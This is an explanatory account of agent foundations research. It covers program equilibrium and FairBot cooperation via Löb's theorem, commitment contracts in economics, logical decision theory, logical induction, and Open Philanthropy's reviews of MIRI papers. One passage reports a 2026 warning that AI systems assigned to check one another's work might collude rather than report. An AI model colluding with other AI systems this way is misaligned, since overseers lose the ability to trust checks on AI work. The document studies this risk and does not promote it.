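Economists were working on one part of agent foundations before the field existed. In the 1980s a few theorists began studying games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's code. MIRI's researchers took up the same problem in 2013, and their work came closer to the economists' on this problem than on any other.

### Programs that recognise themselves

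The game is again the prisoner's dilemma, with smaller payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they play only once. Each knows that the other is in the same position and will reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard of the London School of Economics avoided the question of what rationality requires by replacing the players with programs. He borrowed an idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with a complete description of themselves, coded as a number, on their foreheads. In his imaginary tournament, every program reads its opponent's code before it plays.

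Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. To recognise itself, it stores its instructions once, as a quotation, and checks that the opponent consists of that text followed by the same text in quotation marks. If two programs instead tried to simulate each other, each would have to simulate the other's simulation, and neither would finish.

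Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play one another once. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 points in each of its four games against other copies and 1 point in each of the other five, for a total of 13.

Howard also described a program on a fast computer that works out what a slower program will do and copies it. The slower program then faces a version of Newcomb's problem and does best by cooperating. Just before the article went to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had proved the result about self-recognition in an unpublished 1984 paper.

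### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz, of the Technion in Israel, developed a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He had in mind internet markets, where programs already placed bids for people. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player would gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. It is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the moves are programs.

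In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz's program does the same as MIRROR. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

Tennenholtz extended this to every game with a finite number of players and strategies. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. The programs carry out the agreed plan if they all match, and punish a player whose program differs. Economists already had similar results, called folk theorems, for repeated games, where the punishment comes in later rounds. Tennenholtz's paper appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*, the journal that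 had published the debate about the absent-minded driver.

The weakness is that the programs must match character for character. If one player adds a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, the texts differ and both programs defect. Howard had noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same effect, and remarked that cooperating only with one's own type is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program so that it also recognises similar ones.

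### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which they developed at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program's cooperation to depend on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent is written. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

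Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016) reported in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, all got this wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which also led a program to take $5 when it could have had $10: a system that can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true can prove the claim. Vladimir Slepnev first applied the theorem to this case. Call the programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, and suppose that different people wrote them:

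1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, FairBot 1 will find it and cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate would yield a proof about each one. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
4. Step 3 follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
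6. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. The argument also works if the programs are written in different languages, and even if their formal systems aren't exactly the same.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues saw this as a fault. They imagined someone with a cold whose virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. The virus counts as cooperating because it doesn't mutate, but nobody would feel obliged to reciprocate by infecting their friends.

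Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

The second proof needs a stronger formal system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. We can be certain that no such proof exists only if we assume that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes that consistency as an extra axiom for the second proof.

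No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues noted that two earlier papers, by Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992, had reached similar impossibility results. Their own programs also gave no guidance on bargaining, where several cooperative outcomes are possible and the players prefer different ones. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial.

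### Limited proofs and simulations

No real program can search through every proof. Critch's version of FairBot considers only proofs shorter than some number of characters, k, and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's original theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version that does. If the limits are high enough, two such programs cooperate even if their limits differ. The result covers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, provided that they raise their limits enough for longer opponents.

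Neither paper appeared in an economics journal. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version of the FairBot paper from a 2014 workshop at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, and Critch's theorem as published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that needs no proofs. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, the program cooperates with a small probability without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. If the probability is 5 per cent and two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations averages 20 runs. It ends when one run cooperates without simulating, and every run above it then cooperates too. An opponent that always defects gets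 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 on average, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With three players, however, each run may start two more, so the simulations can multiply forever.

### Contracts about contracts

Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a player can gain by giving up options, for example by hiring an agent and giving the agent instructions that nobody can revoke. Commitments that depend on other people's commitments are harder to analyse. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The paper's solution is to let each commitment depend on the text of the other shop's advertisement rather than on the resulting price.

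In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, they settle amicably. The arrangement is voluntary, since either spouse could do without a lawyer.

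Kalai and colleagues also extended Tennenholtz's theorem. In one of their games, two players can fight or give way. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Taking turns fighting would average them 5 each, but they play only once. If they choose independently and fight with the same probability, each can expect at most 3.125. The commitments that Kalai and colleagues allowed include a joint lottery, which neither player can rig, to decide who fights, so each can expect 5.

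*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) appeared in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, and used some of the same logic as MIRI's researchers. An earlier version discusses tax law in Pennsylvania, which exempts workers from other states if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal agreement is one that exempts people from any state with a reciprocal agreement, so the definition refers to itself. Peters and Szentes dealt with this by using Gödel's method to calculate a number from each contract's text, and letting contracts depend on one another's numbers. They showed how to write a contract that in effect exempts the other state's residents if that state's contract has the same number as its own.

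Their main results show that players with private information can generally achieve less with these contracts than a central planner could achieve for them. Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* connects this work to the papers by Tennenholtz and by Kalai and colleagues, and to further papers on private information from 2013. Economists would publish work on self-reference and Gödel numbers if it answered a question about contracts.

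An economist interested in which payoffs are possible learned little from FairBot, because Tennenholtz had already proved that programs could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Barasz and colleagues had made that cooperation less fragile, which matters more to someone who intends to build the programs. MIRI had a further reason to care, since Soares and Fallenstein hoped the result would help explain how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take. They wrote that game theory "informs, but does not define" their research.

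### A move or a rule of choice

In the economists' models, a player commits by making a move, such as hiring a lawyer, publishing an advertisement or submitting a program, and chooses that move like any other. Causal decision theory (CDT) can handle this choice. For example, submitting Tennenholtz's program affects what the other program does, because the other program reads it.

FDT and UDT build commitment into the definition of a rational choice. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives an example in which you are a program playing against FairBot. FairBot has already run, and you may even know its move. Under CDT and EDT, you should defect because you can no longer change that move. Yudkowsky says you should cooperate because FairBot's move depended on what it could prove about yours.

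An economist could agree that a programmer should submit a program that cooperates with FairBot. The dispute is over whether the program chooses rationally when it cooperates, or carries out an instruction that was rational to give. Critch wrote that classical game theory was inadequate for programs that read one another's code. That is true of the original game, in which the only moves are to cooperate and defect. But a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, so it belongs to classical game theory.

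The theories differ more when nobody has had a chance to commit, whether through a lawyer or a submitted program. In the standard economic model, two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma will then both defect. FDT may tell them to cooperate if they reason alike. An economist would want to know how often people reason alike, and how closely.

### The introduction for economists

Yudkowsky wrote the introduction for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that LessWrong later absorbed. Philosophers, computer scientists and general readers had separate versions. LessWrong's *Guide to logical decision theory*, meant to direct readers to the right version, was never finished. "Logical decision theory" is Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT.

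One of its topics is voting. According to the standard analysis, your vote matters only if it decides the election, which is very unlikely. Yudkowsky suggested that you should consider everyone who uses the same reasoning as you to decide whether to vote. Suppose there are 50,000 of you, and together you have a 1 per cent chance of swinging a result that you value at $1 billion. Voting is then worth $10 million to the group, or $200 each, so you should vote if it costs you less than that.

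Another is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the textbook account, a rational responder accepts $1, since it is better than nothing. Yudkowsky's responder always accepts a fair offer, here $5, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that making them doesn't pay. It accepts $4 with probability 0.83 and $3 with probability 0.71:

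Offer $5: 1 × $5 = $5

Offer $4: 0.83 × $6 = $4.98

Offer $3: 0.71 × $7 = $4.97

The proposer does best by being fair, but two players with slightly different ideas of fairness will still usually reach a deal. Yudkowsky thought this might be an original contribution to economics, but conceded "We are not professional economists". He had not derived what counts as fair, and doubted that it was possible to do so.

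Elsewhere he was less cautious. He wrote that if his position was anywhere near valid, the textbook verdicts were "just an honest mistake", and economists should think it over for a year or two and then announce that voting can be rational.

Economists have other explanations for these cases. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, which would explain why they turn down $1 in the ultimatum game. The model changes the assumption about what people want but keeps the same rule of choice, much as Schwarz did when he suggested that a proud person would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Yudkowsky wrote that people who play the ultimatum game look more like followers of his theories than of CDT, but their behaviour fits a dislike of unfairness just as well. Economists who define preferences by choices would be even harder to convince, since they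 can describe any consistent pattern of refusals as a preference. To persuade economists, Yudkowsky would have needed a case in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Yudkowsky also compared Parfit's hitchhiker to a central bank that says it won't rescue reckless banks, although everyone can see that it will want to when the time comes. Economists have written a lot about such promises. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that governments do better when bound by rules, so they too treated commitment as a move in the game.

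The theory was also unfinished where economists would have needed it most. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had formally analysed the prisoner's dilemma for agents who, like people, are only fairly confident about how the other will reason. An agent following his formula for rational choice would also give in to a sufficiently clever blackmailer.

### Evidence of a response

Binmore came closest to giving an economist's verdict on the basic idea. He proposed that players exchange complete descriptions of themselves but, as Barasz and colleagues noted, rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. However, he was writing in 1987, long before FDT and UDT existed.

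Safety researchers have continued to borrow from economics. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, published on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, builds on a folk theorem by the economist Françoise Forges and lets players reveal private information conditionally. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) build on the work of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, and combine it with that of Barasz and Critch. They also draw on information design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose what players know.

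Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify their results and settled a question that Critch and others had left open about two proof-searching programs. They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. MIRI's researchers would have welcomed this in 2013, but Duclaux and colleagues treat it as a warning, because AI systems assigned to check one another's work might collude instead.

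None of this shows what economists think of FDT or UDT. If most of them have ignored the theories, that is weaker evidence than the philosophy journal's rejection, because referees at economics journals may never have been asked to review either theory.

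## What is logical uncertainty, and what does logical induction achieve?

An agent that follows FDT has to reason about its own output before it knows what the output is, so it needs probabilities for claims that mathematics already settles. A simpler example is the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Nobody has time to compute that digit, and no known pattern favours any of the ten possibilities, so 1/10 seems the right probability. But the standard laws of probability allow the claim only a probability of 0 or 1.

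### Why the axioms rule out one-tenth

Two laws are enough to show this. A claim that cannot be false has probability 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Now suppose that A implies B. Then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1:

P(A) + P(not B) ≤ 1

P(not B) is 1 − P(B), so P(A) ≤ P(B). A claim is always at least as probable as anything that implies it.

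Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the digit is a 7". If the digit is a 7, there is no possible case in which A is true and B is false, so A implies B. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, a perfectly coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is anything else, by the same argument the reasoner must be certain of "not B" and give B probability 0.

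Uncertainty about a coin toss causes no such trouble, because mathematics doesn't determine how the coin landed. The reasoner has to look, and Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from what they see. They could work out the digit by thinking alone, but the theory assumes that they have already done so.

The usual defence of the axioms doesn't help. Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that if your probabilities break the axioms, a bookmaker can sell you a "Dutch book", a set of bets that you consider fair but that lose money whatever happens. Suppose you value at 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit will sell you tickets if it is not a 7 and buy them from you if it is. You lose 10 cents or 90 cents on each, whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990, the bookmaker wins only by knowing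 more arithmetic than you do.

### What each field wanted

The statistician I. J. Good noticed the difficulty in 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for people with limited time. He later distinguished perfect rationality from "type II rationality", which takes the effort of thinking into account, as Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. In 1967 Leonard Savage, whose own axioms assume logical omniscience, gave the example of a remote digit of pi and asked for a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking. The same year the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a realistic theory should judge people's bets by what they know, not by everything that follows from it.

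Philosophers of science came to the problem from another direction. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. Bayes' theorem seems to leave no room for that:

P(theory | shift) = P(shift | theory) × P(theory) / P(shift)

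Everyone was already certain of the shift, so both P(shift) and P(shift | theory) were 1, and the probability of the theory should not have changed. Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980. Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that people learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that the theory implies the shift. They could learn it only if they had been uncertain of it before. Garber therefore wanted an account that allowed some ignorance of logic, but he still required anyone who accepts both A and "A implies B" to accept B.

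In 1964 the philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman worked out what coherence means for a language that can describe infinitely many things. In 2004 he proposed that reasoners with limited resources need only be coherent within a limited set of sentences. Logicians who study knowledge have faced a version of this problem since Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, because in their standard systems an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as finding the right balance between idealising agents and respecting the limits of their logical abilities.

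In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman considered an agent who has to decide how to decide, and so on without end. In 1999 he proved a representation theorem for people who may treat two descriptions of the same act differently because they haven't noticed that the descriptions are equivalent. The states in his model include logically impossible ones. He wanted to describe such a person's choices by a utility function and probabilities, as Savage had done for ideal people, rather than to propose a way to estimate digits of pi.

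Computer scientists could quantify how unrealistic omniscience is. Checking by brute force whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is always true means trying every combination of truth values. With 300 basic statements there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers in proof complexity study whether shorter proofs exist, and they have long suspected that some always-true formulas have no proof of manageable length. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that philosophers' theories of knowledge should take such facts into account. For a computer scientist, a solution would have to be a procedure with a known running time.

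### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and his co-authors, who all gave MIRI as their affiliation, started from the Dutch book argument and limited what the bookmaker can do. In their model, a reasoner publishes prices every day for sentences in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner must buy and sell at the published prices.

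A deductive process slowly releases theorems. On day n, it might release every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to estimate the probability that a sentence is true well before its proof appears.

The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader produces a strategy that turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy or sell. The trader must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

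To see why, consider a sentence that means "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are a bargain; otherwise it is false and they are worthless. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, the reasoner would have no safe price. If the trader's orders change smoothly with the price, then somewhere between the prices at which it buys and those at which it sells, there is one at which it does not trade.

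A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while its possible losses are limited. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day 100, the trader's possible loss always stays below $50, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues call a computable sequence of prices a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

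A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "X or Y" is a theorem but neither X nor Y is one. Ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents cost $5. Once "X or Y" is released as a theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 together, because at least one of the two sentences must be true. The accounts therefore value a trader's shares under every combination of truth values that basic logic and the released theorems allow, without waiting for each share to pay out.

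### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm begins by listing every permitted trader. A computer cannot always tell whether a program will finish in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program exceeds its limit or fails to produce a valid strategy on a given day, it makes no trade that day.

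The algorithm then scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than its budget in any outcome that has not been ruled out. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, the list includes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

Next the algorithm combines all these versions into one large trader, the "trading firm". The version of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so trader 3 with a $4 budget has a weight of 1/128. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can lose at most $2. If trader 3 could gain without limit on a $4 budget, 1/128 of its gains would also grow without limit, and the losses of all the others could not cancel them. So if any trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

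The remaining step is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. This uses a rule that adjusts any list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade that day. The rule raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the listed prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell. Any result above 1 becomes 1, and any result below 0 becomes 0. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

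With such a list, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. None of these can make money. A computer may not be able to write the exact prices as fractions, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. Since the firm never exploits the market, none of the listed traders does either.

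### What a logical inductor learns

Most proofs of the main theorems show that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit that to make unlimited money. For example, the price of every sentence eventually approaches a fixed value. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The settled prices are coherent. Theorems end at $1 and refutable sentences at $0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. If neither a sentence nor its negation is provable, its price ends strictly between 0 and 1. If that price instead fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, and so on. It would never risk more than $1 in total but could collect any number of shares that might each be worth $1.

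A simple program could achieve that much by waiting for proofs. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, running the program proves the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2", though this may take extremely long. These sentences are easy to write down, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long its proof would take. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to total about $1, even while the inductor cannot tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

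If a list of claims looks random to every permitted trader, the prices approach the frequency with which such claims are true. For claims that distant digits of pi are 7s, the prices approach 10 per cent, provided that no permitted trader can pick out digits more likely than others to be 7s. Nobody has proved that pi meets this condition, but the known digits give no reason to doubt it.

The reasoner can also have accurate beliefs about its own prices. Consider a sentence for each day n that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. A price near zero would make the sentence true, and a price near a dollar would make it false. The prices therefore approach 80 cents, so closely that no trader can predict which side they will fall on. The reasoner's current estimates also come to match what it expects to estimate later. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability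 above 95 per cent, it gives the claim at least about 95 per cent under that supposition now.

This last result bears on Vingean reflection, the question of how a machine can trust a smarter successor. A logical inductor for arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, but it comes to assign a high probability to there being no proof of a contradiction within any length that a computable function can specify. However, the theorem about future estimates covers only the reasoner's own estimates, and a successor might have a different design or goals.

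Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They took this as evidence for the criterion, since the case for ordinary probability theory also rests partly on how much follows from avoiding Dutch books. Hacking and Eells had asked for a weaker Dutch book test that a limited reasoner can pass, and the algorithm passes such a test.

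### Slow, and silent about any particular day

Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches blindly through lists of prices for a set of traders that grows every day. In 1967 Savage had wanted a way to concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision, but the algorithm cannot do this and spreads its effort over all sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper for the TARK conference, adds that the way the prices change is "not very transparent".

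The deeper limitation is that the guarantees concern the long run, which a faster algorithm would not change. Anyone could take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from one day of bad prices. The same is true of the first million days. So the criterion does not determine the probability of any particular claim on any particular day, including the claim about the digit of pi.

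No general rule can give the length of the wait either. If a computable rule gave, for every theorem, the day after which its price stays above any chosen level short of $1, a program could use the rule to tell theorems from other sentences. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in general. Computer scientists are used to regret bounds, which give a figure for any number of rounds, but logical inductors have no comparable figure. Critch, a co-author of the logical induction paper, and David Krueger noted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

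The agent foundations researchers had a further reason to be dissatisfied, because they wanted to know what an agent should do. In 2017 Garrabrant explained why an agent can't simply take its probabilities from a logical inductor and choose the act with the highest expected utility. The market corrects a price only when the truth is revealed, and nobody observes the result of an act that the agent doesn't take. If the prices imply that taking $10 would yield nothing, the agent takes $5 instead, and no trader can profit from knowing that the prices are wrong. The program that took $5 because of a misleading proof could make the same mistake with probabilities.

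One remedy is for the agent to choose at random occasionally, so that it learns the results of actions it would not otherwise take. Garrabrant did not think a theory of rationality should need this.

### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, gave up on assigning a value to every option and instead judged an agent only by the rewards it actually receives over a long series of decisions. In their test case, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The only recommendation in standard theory is to calculate the digit and take the better option. For an agent that can't calculate it, 0.6 is clearly better than an even chance of 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that recommends taking the 0.6 in that case.

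In their construction, hypotheses replace the traders. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent holds an auction among them. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit, so one that keeps promising more than the agent expects eventually gets another trial. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so on average the agent does not end up expecting more than it gets.

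This approach handles a problem that has no consistent solution for a logically omniscient agent. The agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5 on this problem and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent knows it will take the sure 0.5, it also knows that the second option is worth 1, so it should switch. But if it knows it will switch, the second option is worth 0, so it should switch back. An agent of the new kind never needs to know what the second option would have paid. It gets 0 whenever it takes that option, so any hypothesis that predicts a higher payoff loses money, and in the long run the agent takes the sure 0.5 almost every time.

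In Newcomb's problem these agents learn to take one box, because one-boxing has coincided with high rewards. They generally choose as EDT recommends, though they don't calculate the conditional probabilities EDT uses. When two of them play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can settle into cooperation, even though each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that they can also settle arbitrarily close to any other pattern that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, so the theory doesn't predict whether they will cooperate.

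The new theory shares a weakness with logical induction, since its agents behave well only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues denied that any theory could tell a person at what odds to bet on a single unproved conjecture. They also left open whether their agents could be given the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor. Except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit must itself run for longer than that limit.

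### Work in 2026

Researchers have recently applied similar ideas to AI systems that exist or that they hope to build. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which cites the logical induction paper, proposes using Dutch books with bounded resources to define understanding for language models and to provide an objective for training them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that may be uncertain even about statements it could in principle deduce, because its computing resources are limited.

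Others returned to the older philosophical problem of finding what Hilary Putnam had asked for, an inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a machine could compute. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved that no computable function can assign such probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem probability 1 and obeying the addition law. With such a function, a computer could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, whichever kept the probability that all the accepted sentences are true above zero. The result would be a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic that a computer could write out, but Gödel proved that no such theory exists.

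A logical inductor avoids this result because its prices are never both computable and fully coherent. A computer can calculate each day's prices, but they become fully coherent only in the limit, which no computer can calculate. Mercier and colleagues considered probabilities that a computer can only approach in the limit, and rejected them because nobody can tell how close the current estimate is: "a miss here is as good as a mile". That objection also applies to a logical inductor's final prices. But they ended by looking for a computable function that need not know every theorem but still "learns logically", and said they were unsure how to define one. Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed an answer ten years earlier, with daily prices that a computer can calculate and that improve as theorems appear. Mercier and colleagues cite Hacking, Garber and Gaifman, but not *Logical Induction*.

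## What did computer scientists say when asked to review the work?

Before the logical induction paper appeared in September 2016, several computer scientists reviewed the work that led to it, and most were unimpressed. They objected to algorithms too slow to use and to guarantees that hold only in the long run. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews to help it decide how much money to give MIRI. It later published nine of them, and MIRI published its replies.

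### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy considered five papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI had put forward as particularly noteworthy. It had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would be likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped write.

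Christiano was one of four technical advisers, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote the external reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, had not yet been written up. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and asked them to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

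The external reviewers assessed whether a paper's arguments were sound, whether its results were new, how hard they would be for someone else to derive, and what they contributed to understanding how to reason well with limited deduction. Only the advisers had to say whether the research would make AI safer, so a professor who thought fears about AI were absurd could still have praised a paper.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers, covering the three finished papers. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He also published the forecasts he had made before the papers went out to reviewers.

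### Software that checks proofs about itself

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, had appeared at a 2015 conference on theorem-proving software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. As in Vingean reflection, Gödel's theorem prevents the program from proving that its own logic is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of assumptions, each stating that a certain number of extremely large infinite sets exist. They showed that any statement provable from the existence of *n* such sets, in a copy of HOL described inside HOL, is true if *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that starts by assuming ten could approve a successor that assumes nine, which could approve one that assumes eight,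 and so on. They also wrote software that produces the necessary proofs automatically.

The external reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and an important milestone. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic before. The reviewer said about 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like this immediately, because it takes both advanced mathematical logic and programming skill. Universities could train a few more each year, the reviewer added, but they mostly used their resources for "other, more fashionable topics". Someone with the right background could probably finish the software in well under a year.

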